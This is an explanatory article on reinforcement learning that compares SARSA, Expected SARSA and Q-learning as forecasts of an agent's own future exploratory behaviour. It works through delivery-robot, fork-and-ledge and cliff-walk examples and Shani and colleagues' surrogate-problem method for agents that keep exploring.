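# On-policy and off-policy value estimates as predictions of an agent's own future behavior

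## What does a learned value assume about the agent's next moves?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and faces a new situation in which it must act again. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so it needs to judge an action by what comes after it. Many methods do this by learning values, which are estimates of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a given action now.

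The results of an action depend partly on what the agent does next. A chess move that wins with perfect play may lose if the player blunders later, so estimating the move's value requires an assumption about how the player will continue. On-policy methods estimate what an action is worth if the agent keeps behaving as it currently does, while off-policy methods estimate what it is worth under some other way of behaving, usually the best one available. The standard examples are SARSA, which is on-policy, and Q-learning, which is off-policy, and their formulas differ in a single term.

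### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a building. It starts in a hall and can go into a corridor or a workshop. The corridor is slow but safe, and taking it delivers the parcel for a reward of 6 and ends the trip. The workshop is quicker, but entering it gives a reward of −1. Once inside, the robot can drive forward, which delivers the parcel for a reward of 10, or turn, which sends it into a shelf of glassware for a reward of −20. Either action ends the trip.

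This is a small Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. It has a set of states (here the hall, the workshop and the end of the trip), a set of actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state and reward for every state and action. In the robot's building every action has one certain result, but the rule can involve chance, as it would if a wet floor made the robot skid one time in fifty. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so they are the same however the robot reached the workshop.

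The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each extra step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 10 that the robot earns on its second step counts as 9 when it leaves the hall. Discounting also keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. A policy, π, is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

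If the robot drives forward after entering the workshop, the value of entering is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If it turns, the value is −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. If it turns with probability p, the value is 8 − 27p. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor don't determine p, so the value of entering is undefined until someone specifies what the robot does inside. The corridor, with a value of 6, is the better route when p exceeds 2/27, or about 7%.

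Formal definitions therefore tie every value to a policy. Sutton's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996) defines the action value, or Q-value, as the expected future reward from starting in a state, taking an action, and "thereafter following policy π". Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches the policy to the value as a subscript. In an action value, the policy governs only what happens after the first action, so an agent can estimate the value of going to the workshop even if its policy would never send it there.

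### Two equations, one different term

The discounted reward from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the discounted reward from the next step on. This lets one express the value of an action through the values of the actions that can follow it. For a fixed policy π, the result is the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

```
Qπ(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r + γ · Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) · Qπ(s′, a′) ]
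```

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r is the reward on that step. The outer sum averages over the possible next states, and the inner sum averages over the actions the agent may take in each one, weighting each action by the probability that the policy picks it.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and every finite Markov decision process has at least one. Its values, Q∗, obey a Bellman equation of their own:

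```
Q∗(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]
```

The two equations differ only in the term that follows γ, which is an average over the next actions for a fixed policy and a maximum over them for the optimal policy. Suppose the robot's policy in the workshop is to drive forward nine times in ten and turn once in ten. The average is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so entering the workshop is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. The maximum is 10, so entering is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the alternative is a corridor worth 6, the corridor is the better choice under the average and the workshop is the better choice under the maximum.

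On a trip longer than the robot's two steps, the average (or the maximum) applies at every later step too, because the Q on the right-hand side obeys the same equation as the Q on the left. A value under π therefore predicts the return if, after the first action, the agent follows π until the trip ends, while a value under the optimal policy predicts the return if the agent makes no mistakes after that action.

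### Learning from one step at a time

Someone who knows all the probabilities and rewards can calculate the solution to either equation. A learning agent usually has only its experience of being in state s, taking action a, receiving reward r and landing in state s′. It can wait until the trip ends, add up the rewards and average these totals over many trips. Or it can bootstrap: it adds the reward it just received to γ times its current estimate for s′, then moves its old estimate for s part of the way toward that sum, called the target.

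Bootstrapping builds estimates from other estimates. Sutton acknowledged that this could in principle produce very poor estimates, or values that grow without limit, because estimates never become exact in large problems. In the same paper, however, Sutton gave evidence that bootstrapping helps. On four tasks, including balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, Sutton compared settings that ranged from relying on the very next estimate to relying entirely on actual outcomes. Results were best at settings in between and worst when the agent relied on outcomes alone.

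Bootstrapping introduces an assumption about the agent's future behavior. The full record of a trip contains everything the robot did, including any glass it broke. A bootstrapped update keeps only the first step of that record and replaces the rest with an estimate, so the method's designer must choose which policy's behavior the estimate describes.

The choice matters mainly because the agent cannot always do what it thinks best. If it did, it would never learn about the actions it has not tried. The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration. The agent takes the action with the highest current estimate, called the greedy action, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. With k actions, it takes the greedy one with probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each other action with probability ε/k. If ε is 0.2 and the robot already knows that forward is the better move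 in the workshop, it drives forward with probability 0.9 and turns with probability 0.1. Such a turn is an exploratory mistake, a non-greedy action that the agent takes to learn and that turns out to reduce its reward.

Even a good learning rule depends heavily on how the agent explores. *Turing Award 2025*, a memoir by Christopher Watkins, who devised Q-learning, illustrates this with a 500-by-500 grid and ε = 0.1. When the starting estimates are below the true values, the agent settles into suboptimal habitual paths. Starting them above the true values fixes this in a small grid but makes the agent explore far too much in a larger problem. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm", and that the other half is controlling exploration.

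### Three targets from one transition

Here are the update rules for SARSA, Q-learning and the closely related Expected SARSA. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far an estimate moves on each update, and b ranges over the actions available in s′.

```
SARSA           Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
Expected SARSA  Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Σ_b π(b | s′) · Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]
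Q-learning      Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]
```

In the SARSA rule, a′ is the action the agent has picked in s′. The Expected SARSA rule averages the estimates for all the actions the policy might pick there, and the Q-learning rule uses the highest estimate, whether or not the agent goes on to take the corresponding action.

For example, suppose the robot's estimate for entering the workshop is 4, and it has learned from earlier trips that going forward is worth 10 and turning is worth −20. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the robot enters the workshop, receives a reward of −1, and then randomly selects the turn.

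| Method | Target | New estimate | The target as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19 | −7.5 | "I will do what I just did" |
| Expected SARSA | −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3 | 4.65 | "I will act as my policy does on average" |
| Q-learning | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 6 | "I will do what is best" |

SARSA makes this very low update, which treats the accident as certain, only on the one trip in ten when the accident happens. On the other nine, the robot picks forward, the SARSA target is 8, and the estimate moves to 6, as it does under Q-learning. The average over both cases is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−7.5) = 4.65, exactly the Expected SARSA result. SARSA and Expected SARSA therefore make the same forecast on average, but Expected SARSA avoids the noise from sampling the next action and needs slightly more calculation per step.

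Over many trips the SARSA estimate hovers around 5.3, and it settles there if the step size shrinks suitably. The Expected SARSA estimate goes directly to 5.3. The Q-learning estimate climbs to 8 and stays there however many times the robot hits the shelf. Q-learning counts the penalty for broken glass against the turn itself, but the maximum keeps that penalty from passing back to the decision in the hall. A Q-learning robot will therefore keep preferring the workshop, and with ε fixed at 0.2 it will average 5.3 on trips through it, when it would have averaged 6 in the corridor. The textbook example of this reversal uses a path along a cliff.

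Both numbers are correct. The robot will earn 5.3 on average if it enters the workshop and keeps exploring, while entering would be worth 8 if it had stopped exploring.

Q-learning's forecast assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest current estimate, which early in learning is only the one that looks best so far. This maximum also tends to be too high. If ten actions are all truly worth 0 and their estimates scatter on both sides of 0, the largest estimate will almost certainly be positive. An agent that predicts its future from the maximum of noisy estimates therefore tends to overestimate it, even when it never explores.

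### Behavior policy and target policy

The behavior policy chooses the agent's actions while the agent learns. The target policy is the one whose value the agent is estimating, so the estimate assumes that the agent will follow this policy in the future. A method is on-policy when the two policies are the same and off-policy when they differ.

In SARSA, the ε-greedy policy is both the behavior policy and the target policy. In Q-learning, the behavior policy is ε-greedy but the target policy is greedy. Expected SARSA can be on-policy or off-policy, because the probabilities in its average need not match the ones the agent acts on. If they do match, as in the worked example, the method is on-policy. If the designer uses the greedy policy's probabilities instead, all the weight falls on the highest estimate, and the rule becomes Q-learning. When ε is 0, SARSA and Q-learning also have the same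 target, though a SARSA agent picks its next action before the update and a Q-learning agent picks it after.

Separating the behavior policy from the target policy is useful beyond exploration. An off-policy agent can learn from actions it did not choose, such as those logged from a human expert or an older controller, because its value estimates do not require its future actions to resemble the data. The conditions for convergence are also simpler. Given suitable step sizes, Q-learning values converge to Q∗ under any behavior policy that keeps trying every action in every state, whereas SARSA values do so only if exploration also fades away.

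### Where the algorithms came from

Q-learning grew out of a question about animals. In 1987 Watkins, who was working on expert systems at Philips Research Labs in England, read a paper by Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on learning to balance a pole. While looking for a theory to explain why their algorithm worked, Watkins found Bellman's methods in a 1962 textbook. Those methods required full knowledge of the decision process. As *Turing Award 2025* recounts, Watkins then asked how a small animal could learn an optimal policy if it lived inside such a process without knowing its structure. Watkins's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), showed that an animal could learn the optimal values of its actions directly, with no model of its surroundings and only a short memory. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out that the proof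 in the thesis did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected version in 1992.

SARSA began as a variation on Q-learning. Rummery and Niranjan (1994), at Cambridge's engineering department, trained neural networks to steer a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal. They called their update rule "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning" and reported that it was more robust than the standard Q-learning update. George John proposed the averaging version, Expected SARSA, in the same year. The name SARSA lists the five things the update needs: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Sutton suggested it, according to a footnote in O'Reilly's textbook chapter *SARSA*, though Rummery and Niranjan preferred their own name.

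## Why do SARSA and Q-learning take different paths past a cliff?

As with the delivery robot, SARSA and Q-learning can choose different routes even when the rewards are the same. The standard example, a walk along the edge of a cliff, has 48 squares and is tedious to solve by hand. A smaller problem has the same structure and needs only arithmetic.

### A fork and a ledge

An agent at a fork can choose Long or Short. Long always gives a reward of −6 and ends the trip. Short gives a reward of −1 and leads to a ledge, where the agent chooses between Step, with a reward of −1, and Jump, with a reward of −100. Either choice on the ledge ends the trip. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

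Suppose the agent has tried both routes often enough to learn what each is worth, and now takes the one with the higher estimate. It is still ε-greedy on the ledge, where it has two actions, so it jumps with probability ε/2.

Both learners find that Step is worth −1, Jump −100 and Long −6. They disagree only about Short. Q-learning adds the cost of reaching the ledge to the best value available there, which gives −1 − 1 = −2 whatever ε is. SARSA in effect adds the average value of what the agent does there:

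```
Short = −1 + (1 − ε/2) · (−1) + (ε/2) · (−100) = −2 − 49.5ε
```

This falls below −6 once ε exceeds 4/49.5, or about 0.08.

| ε on the ledge | Q-learning's value for Short | SARSA's value for Short | Q-learner's route | SARSA's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | Short | Short |
| 0.05 | −2 | −4.48 | Short | Short |
| 0.1 | −2 | −6.95 | Short | Long |
| 0.2 | −2 | −11.9 | Short | Long |

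SARSA's value for Short is the average return an agent gets by taking it. At ε = 0.05, the Q-learner's prediction is therefore too optimistic by about 2.5, but this does no harm because Short is still the better route. At ε = 0.1, the error leads the Q-learner to choose Short when Long is better. Over 1,000 trips, it jumps off the cliff about 50 times and gets a total return of about −6,950. It predicted −2,000, and Long would have returned −6,000.

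More experience doesn't correct the Q-learner, because the maximum in its update keeps the penalty for a jump from passing back to the fork, as it did with the robot's broken glass. The shortfall shows up only in the total reward for each trip, which a one-step update doesn't use.

SARSA has no rule against jumping. If the penalty for Jump were 50 instead of 100, SARSA would value Short at −4.45 at ε = 0.1 and would take it, jumping on one trip in twenty. It avoids the ledge only when the expected penalty from its mistakes there outweighs the benefit of the shorter path, which is a much weaker guarantee than a safety constraint.

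Similar examples go back to the 1990s. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) credit the observation to George John and to Sutton and Barto, and John's *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (1994) states the idea in its title. Their version has three states and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, the two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, they are worth 58.6 and 58.8, so the order flips. Exploration lowers both values by more than 16 points but changes the small gap between them by only about one point.

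### The cliff walk

The cliff walk is Example 6.6 in the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The agent moves from the start (S) to the goal (G) on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, and the ten squares between S and G are the cliff (C).

```
top row     .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
            .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
edge row    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
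bottom row  S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move earns −1, except that a move into the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode continues after a fall and ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so one episode can include several falls. *QnRL* (2026), a paper on quantum reinforcement learning that uses the task as a test, gives the best possible return as −13. The agent gets this by moving up once, right eleven times along the edge of the cliff, and down once.

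The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so it can walk along the edge safely if it doesn't explore. After the early stages of learning, every fall results from an exploratory move.

With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the 13-move path along the edge, while SARSA learns a 17-move path that climbs to the top row, crosses there and comes down on the far side. In Sutton and Barto's plot of reward per episode over 500 episodes, SARSA settles at around −25 and Q-learning at around −50.

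Other studies found the same split with different settings. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) trained both algorithms on a cliff world with ε = 0.3. Q-learning again moved along the edge, a path the paper calls optimal "under the assumption that subsequent actions are also optimal", while SARSA stayed farther away. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) reports a simulation with ε = 0.1 in which Q-learning quickly formed a rough estimate of the optimal values and then tended to walk along the edge, while Expected SARSA soon learned to avoid it.

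### How dangerous is the edge?

The edge path crosses ten squares directly above the cliff. In each one, an ε-greedy agent with four actions moves down by mistake with probability ε/4, which is 0.025 when ε = 0.1. Its chance of falling on each pass is therefore 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

This estimate is slightly low, partly because the agent can also fall from the start square if it makes a stray move right into the first cliff square. With this included, about 24% of attempts end in a fall. The agent restarts after each fall and can fall again, so it averages about 0.32 falls per episode. Each fall subtracts 100 points and wastes about six moves, which lowers the return by roughly 34 points per episode. The 13 moves of the path itself and a couple of harmless detours bring the return to about −49, close to the value in the plot.

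SARSA takes the top row because the risk of falling from the edge outweighs the extra moves. Each step along the edge gives −1 for the move and an expected −2.5 for the possible fall (0.025 × −100). Over ten steps, that risk lowers the expected return by 25, while crossing by the top row lowers it by only 4. At ε = 0.1, the top-row route should average about −21, made up of 17 moves, one or two wasted ones, and nearly 3 points for the risk at the start square, which no route avoids. The −25 in the plot is a little worse, probably because SARSA's estimates keep fluctuating from episode to episode and sometimes lead the agent closer to the cliff.

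A path one row below the top is also sensible. It takes 15 moves, and the agent falls only if it slips down to the edge row and then slips again before climbing back. At ε = 0.1, the expected returns of this path and the top row are within about a point of each other. The edge is the best route for an exploring agent only when ε is below about 0.008, because the expected penalty for falling is then smaller than the penalty for the two extra moves that the next row requires.

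### Why the better policy earns less

Q-learning finds the better policy, in the sense that an agent following it exactly would score −13, the highest possible score. But while ε is 0.1, the agent doesn't follow it exactly. The chance of making thirteen greedy moves in a row is 0.925^13, so only about 36% of episodes follow the path on which Q-learning's estimates are based. The rest include at least one exploratory move, and one such move next to a cliff can greatly lower the score.

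The predicted and obtained returns therefore differ by about 37 points for as long as the agent keeps exploring. Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also causes overestimation, but that error shrinks as the estimates settle, and here it can disappear because the same move always has the same result. A single episode with ε set to 0 would return exactly −13, confirming that the Q-learner's values are correct.

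Q-learning's returns can get worse as the policy it learns gets better. In cliff-walking experiments at ε = 0.1, van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*, were surprised to find that Q-learning did best over the first 100 episodes with a step size somewhat below 1, even though its updates in this task involve no randomness. They attribute this to Q-learning starting with paths that detour away from the cliff and then gradually tightening them. A slightly slower learner spends more of its early episodes on the detours, which would be worse for an agent that made no mistakes but give higher returns to one that still does.

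In the same experiments, SARSA's values diverged at large step sizes, and its average return over 100,000 episodes was worse than over the first 100. SARSA needs small step sizes to average out the noise from sampling its next action. Expected SARSA, which doesn't have this noise, did better than both SARSA and Q-learning at every step size tested.

Off-policy methods do not always learn to walk along the cliff edge. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* introduced G-learning, an off-policy method that avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA did. G-learning estimates the value of a target policy that is deliberately spread over several actions early in training and becomes greedy only as evidence builds up. Since that policy would sometimes step off the edge, its values favor paths farther away. Q-learning walks the edge because its target policy is greedy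 from the start.

### Switching exploration off

If the designer freezes both learners' estimates after training and sets ε to 0, the Q-learner walks along the cliff edge and scores −13 every time, while the SARSA learner takes the top row and scores −17. This reverses their ranking during training, when SARSA scored higher.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that Q-learning agents often train with an ε-greedy policy and are then evaluated with the greedy one. On the cliff task, comparing only the final test results would favor Q-learning, while comparing rewards during training would favor SARSA.

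Which learner is better overall depends on how long each phase lasts. In the plot, the Q-learner loses about 25 points more than SARSA per training episode, or roughly 12,500 over 500 episodes. Once exploration stops, it gains 4 points per episode on SARSA, so it needs more than 3,000 of these episodes to catch up. At the fork, with ε = 0.1 during training, the Q-learner loses 0.95 per trip and later gains 4, so it recovers its losses from 1,000 training trips in about 240 later trips.

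Losses during training may also not matter. *Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, recommends different methods depending on whether they do. An agent that can learn before deployment, for example in a simulator, should act completely at random, use Q-learning, and be deployed once its values have converged. An agent that has to learn on the job should use SARSA and reduce ε over time. Training with completely random actions would not work with SARSA, because it would learn the values of random behavior.

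In this setting, stopping exploration can't make the SARSA learner's route worse. In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) prove that the best policy for an agent that acts at random a fixed fraction of the time does at least as well when that fraction is reduced, even to zero. On the cliff, the top-row route's return improves from about −21 to −17 when exploration stops. The guarantee doesn't extend to agents that choose from a continuous range of actions and explore by adding random noise to their choice. Shani and colleagues show that reducing the noise can sometimes make these agents perform worse.

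SARSA does better still if exploration fades while learning continues. As ε shrinks, so does the penalty for walking near the cliff, and SARSA eventually moves to the edge as well. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA then converges to an optimal policy. They give a schedule that sets ε to c/n in each state, where n is the number of visits to that state and c is between 0 and 1, so that ε falls slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. They also point out that an agent that explores less and less adapts more slowly if its surroundings change.

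Many designers therefore keep ε fixed. Another reason, according to Shani and colleagues, is that people usually choose the schedule for reducing ε by trial and error, without a clear principle. With a fixed ε, SARSA doesn't find the optimal policy, but Singh and colleagues proved that it finds the best policy for an agent that must keep exploring at that rate, which generally differs from the greedy policy that Q-learning finds. Their proof also requires the step size to shrink to zero, which they call "somewhat self-contradictory" because the agent keeps exploring but can no longer learn from what it discovers.

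### Which table is wrong?

Both learners store their estimates in a table with one entry for each action in each square. Four returns are enough to check what the tables say about the start:

| Route | Return with ε = 0 | Average return with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the cliff (Q-learning) | −13 | about −50 |
| Top row (SARSA) | −17 | about −21 |

Q-learning's table gives the start a value of −13, which is correct for an agent that follows the edge path and never explores. This is about 37 too high as a forecast of what the Q-learner will earn during training. SARSA's table gives the start a value of about −21, which is correct for an agent that takes the top row and explores one time in ten. This is about 8 below the best possible score and about 4 below what SARSA's own route would earn without exploration.

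Q-learning and SARSA both correctly learn that stepping off the cliff has a large negative value. Q-learning values moving down from the edge at −113, which is the −100 penalty plus −13 for the rest of the episode after returning to the start. SARSA values it at about −121. The two methods differ in how often they predict the agent will fall. If the ground gave way at random, as often as the agent now slips, Q-learning would avoid the edge too, because those falls would be part of the environment it learns about.

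We can make the same check on a single action in the six-state game from UBC's slides. The agent acts at random 20% of the time and passes a wall that carries a penalty of 100 if hit. As on the cliff, Q-learning takes the quick route past the wall and SARSA takes the longer way round. Both routes lead to the same square, where moving left gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent back to the start. Both learners choose that move, but after 40 million iterations Q-learning's estimate of its value is 26.8 and SARSA's is 15.6. The difference of 11.2 comes from the rounds that follow, because Q-learning's estimate is calculated as if the agent will make no random moves in them.

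## Can an agent treat its own future mistakes as noise in the world?

Q-learning's value estimates account for randomness in the environment but not for the agent's own exploratory mistakes. A designer could therefore make a Q-learning agent cautious by rewriting the decision process so that these mistakes become part of the environment's randomness. Shani and colleagues proved that the best policy in the rewritten process is also the best policy for an agent that must keep exploring, and they tested learning methods based on this idea on video games and simulated robots.

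### The surrogate problem

Suppose the agent chooses the action it estimates to be best, and then, with probability ε, chance replaces this choice with an action drawn from a fixed exploration policy, π₀. In ε-greedy exploration, π₀ gives every action the same probability. We want to know which choices bring the highest return, given that chance will keep replacing some of them.

To find out, Shani and colleagues build a second Markov decision process, the surrogate problem, with the same states, actions and discount factor. Its rewards and transition probabilities mix the original ones with those of the exploration policy:

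```
r_ε(s, a)      = (1 − ε) · r(s, a)      + ε · Σ_b π₀(b | s) · r(s, b)
P_ε(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) · P(s′ | s, a) + ε · Σ_b π₀(b | s) · P(s′ | s, b)
```

In the surrogate problem, the agent always takes the action it chooses, but the results are less certain, as they would be for a driver on an icy road.

In any state s, an agent that follows a policy π in the surrogate problem gets an average reward of r_ε(s, π(s)) and moves to the next state with probabilities P_ε. An agent that chooses by π in the original problem but keeps exploring executes π(s) with probability 1 − ε and a draw from π₀ with probability ε, which gives it the same average reward and next-state probabilities. A policy's Bellman equation depends only on average rewards, transition probabilities and the discount factor, so π has the same value in both problems. Since this holds for every policy, the policy with the highest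 value in the surrogate problem is also the best one for the exploring agent.

So any method for solving ordinary decision processes, including Q-learning, can find the best policy for an agent that makes mistakes. The exploration policy can be any fixed policy, such as an old habit the agent sometimes falls back on, and the rate ε can differ from state to state.

### The fork, rewritten

At the fork in the previous section, Long gives −6, while Short gives −1 and leads to a ledge where Step gives −1 and Jump gives −100. The agent explores only on the ledge. A random action there gives −50.5 on average, so with ε = 0.1 the surrogate rewards on the ledge are:

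```
Step = 0.9 · (−1)   + 0.1 · (−50.5) = −5.95
Jump = 0.9 · (−100) + 0.1 · (−50.5) = −95.05
```

Step is still the better choice, but its value now includes the risk of a fall. A Q-learner takes the maximum, −5.95, and adds the −1 for reaching the ledge. It therefore values Short at −6.95 and takes Long. SARSA gave Short the same value in the original problem. Taking the maximum no longer removes the fall from the forecast, because even the best action can now lead to a fall.

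Shani and colleagues measure how much a single mistake matters in a state with L(s), the value of the state under optimal play minus the value of drawing one action from π₀ there and playing optimally afterwards. On the ledge, L is −1 − (−50.5) = 49.5, which is the number that multiplies ε in SARSA's value for Short, −2 − 49.5ε. On the cliff walk, L is between 26 and 29 in the squares directly above the cliff and 0.75 in most of the top row.

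### A limit on what exploration costs

An agent that plans for its mistakes still earns less than one that makes none. Shani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference:

```
loss ≤ ε · L / (1 − γ)  +  2 · (1 − ε) · γ · δ / (1 − γ)
```

The loss is the largest shortfall, in any state, between the exploring agent's value and the optimal value. L is the largest L(s) in the problem, and δ is the largest error in the agent's estimates of the surrogate problem's values. (The paper writes α for the exploration rate, so its first term reads αL/(1−γ). Here α is the step size.)

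The first term is the bias, which is the reward the agent loses by exploring even when its estimates are perfect. On each step the agent makes a mistake with probability ε and loses at most L on average when it does. The discounted sum over all future steps gives the factor 1/(1−γ). The term is therefore the loss of an agent that spends every step in the state where mistakes lose the most reward. This can happen in a problem with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, where L is 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.05 per step and a discounted total of 0.5, which equals the bound.

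The fork has no discounting, so the formula would divide by zero, but the same reasoning works because the agent reaches the ledge at most once per trip. The loss is at most 49.5ε. At ε = 0.05, the best exploring agent takes Short and loses about 2.5, which equals the limit. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 4.95, but the agent loses only 4 because it takes Long instead.

The Q-learner at ε = 0.1 loses the whole 4.95. The bias term also limits the loss of an agent that has learned the optimal policy perfectly and explores around it without allowing for mistakes, so planning for mistakes does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Such planning helps when a detour, like Long, makes the actual loss smaller than the worst case.

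The second term covers errors in the estimates, which can lead the agent to choose badly. It is multiplied by 1 − ε because a share ε of the agent's actions doesn't depend on the estimates. More exploration therefore raises the first term and lowers the second. If δ stays the same, the total falls as ε rises only when L is less than 2γδ. On the ledge, the estimates would have to be wrong by about 25 before more exploration improved the guarantee. This is a modest benefit, and Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove the surrogate problem is easier to solve than the original.

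### When expecting mistakes keeps the agent at home

If ε varies between states, the bias depends on the largest value of ε(s) · L(s), so a designer can reduce it by exploring less where mistakes do more harm. Shani and colleagues tested this in a maze adapted from the cliff walk, with a narrow passage joining its left and right halves. Reaching the goal on the right gives a reward of 1, falling off the cliff gives −1 and ends the episode, and three squares near the start give a tiny reward.

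The passage is hard to find by chance, and an exploration rate of 0.1 performed badly, so the rate was raised to 0.3. But for an agent that expects to act at random 30% of the time, the best policy is to stay in the left half and never go for the goal. Its forecast is accurate, but the trip would be worth more to an agent that acts at random less often.

They then lowered ε to 0.1 in the passage and the two squares around it, and left it at 0.3 elsewhere. This improved the results of the learners that planned for their mistakes, but it did not help Q-learning, whose forecast assumes no mistakes anywhere and so doesn't change when they become rarer in one place.

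### Making fewer mistakes than planned

As stated in the previous section, an agent that has planned for a certain rate of mistakes does at least as well when the rate falls. In every state, the chosen action is the best one according to the agent's own values in the surrogate problem, so it is worth at least as much as a random draw from π₀ is on average. Lowering the rate from ε to ε′ replaces some of the draws with the chosen action, which adds (ε − ε′) times the difference between their expected values. This difference is never negative, so no state loses value, and gains in later states carry back to earlier ones.

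The gain doesn't always grow as mistakes become rarer, however. A counterexample by Shani and colleagues amounts to a choice between two rooms. Room 1 is worth 0.8 whatever the agent does there. In room 2, one action pays 1 and the other pays 0. The exploration policy always goes to room 2 and always takes the action that pays 0. If the agent expects mistakes 25% of the time, room 2 is worth 0.75, so it chooses room 1. Leaving out discounting, its average return depends on the rate of mistakes it actually makes:

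| Actual rate of mistakes | Return with the old plan | Return with a new plan |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0.8 | 1 |

With the old plan, the agent does better at a 10% mistake rate than at 0%, because its mistakes sometimes take it to room 2, which the plan avoids only because it was made for a higher mistake rate. The guarantee compares the agent with its earlier performance and doesn't ensure that the old plan is still a good one. In this example, a new plan at 0% would earn 0.2 more.

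Even this guarantee can fail for agents that add Gaussian noise to their chosen action. Shani and colleagues show this with a single state and a reward that peaks at actions −1 and +1 and dips between them. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best action to aim for is 0, which earns a little over 0.23 on average because the noise often moves the action toward one of the peaks. Without the noise, the agent takes action 0 exactly and earns less than 0.21. The proof for ε-greedy agents depends on the chosen action being good when taken without noise, but here 0 is a good aim only because the noise usually moves the action away from it.

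### Should the agent record what it chose or what it did?

When exploration replaces an agent's chosen action, the agent can record either action in the experience it learns from. Suppose the agent on the ledge chooses Step, but exploration makes it jump, and it receives a reward of −100. It can record that reward with Jump, the action it executed, or with Step, the action it chose.

Most algorithms record the executed action. The values then describe what happens if the agent really performs each action, so Step is worth −1 and Jump is worth −100. With these records, the usual Q-learning target would drop the penalty, so the method has to put the mistakes into the target itself:

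```
target = r + γ · [ (1 − ε) · max_b Q(s′, b)  +  ε · Σ_b π₀(b | s′) · Q(s′, b) ]
```

Shani and colleagues call this the expected approach. When π₀ is uniform, it is the Expected SARSA target for an ε-greedy policy.

In the surrogate approach, the agent instead records the action it chose, and it can use the Q-learning target unchanged. The −100 then counts against Step, and over many visits the value of choosing Step settles at −5.95, as in the surrogate problem.

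| Value on the ledge (ε = 0.1) | Step | Jump | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | −1 | −100 | 99 |
| Chosen action | −5.95 | −95.05 | 89.1 |

The two kinds of value rank the actions in the same order, because the value of choosing an action is (1 − ε) times the value of executing it, plus a term that is the same for every action in that state. Exact learning with either kind therefore leads to the same policy.

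So Q-learning can take either route at the fork, depending on which actions it records. At ε = 0.1, it takes Short if it records the executed actions and Long if it records the chosen ones. The same issue arises when a supervisor, rather than the agent's own exploration, overrides the choice.

If the agent records only the actions it chooses, and always chooses the greedy one, it may never record any other action, and its estimates for the others may stay wrong. Shani and colleagues could not prove that this simple version converges, but they proved convergence for a version that learns more from exploratory steps. When an action comes from π₀, the same thing could have happened whatever the agent had chosen, so the result can update the values of all the actions in that state. This version also keeps a second table, of executed-action values, to fill in the other updates.

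### Earlier versions of the idea

The target that averages over mistakes is much older than the surrogate problem. Shani and colleagues trace it to John and to *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996). *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) reports that John considered an agent that must explore forever, for example by choosing at random 5% of the time, and found that it learns better when the Q-learning rule accounts for this exploration.

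Littman and Szepesvári also showed that John's rule finds the best policy available to such an agent. They replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with the highest average that any permitted policy can achieve. This operation is a non-expansion, which means that its result never changes by more than the largest change in any estimate. They proved that Q-learning converges with any non-expansion.

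Expected SARSA uses the same target when its policy is ε-greedy. Van Seijen and colleagues proved that it converges under the same conditions as SARSA. Shani and colleagues say their work differs because it keeps the exploration rate constant instead of letting it shrink to zero.

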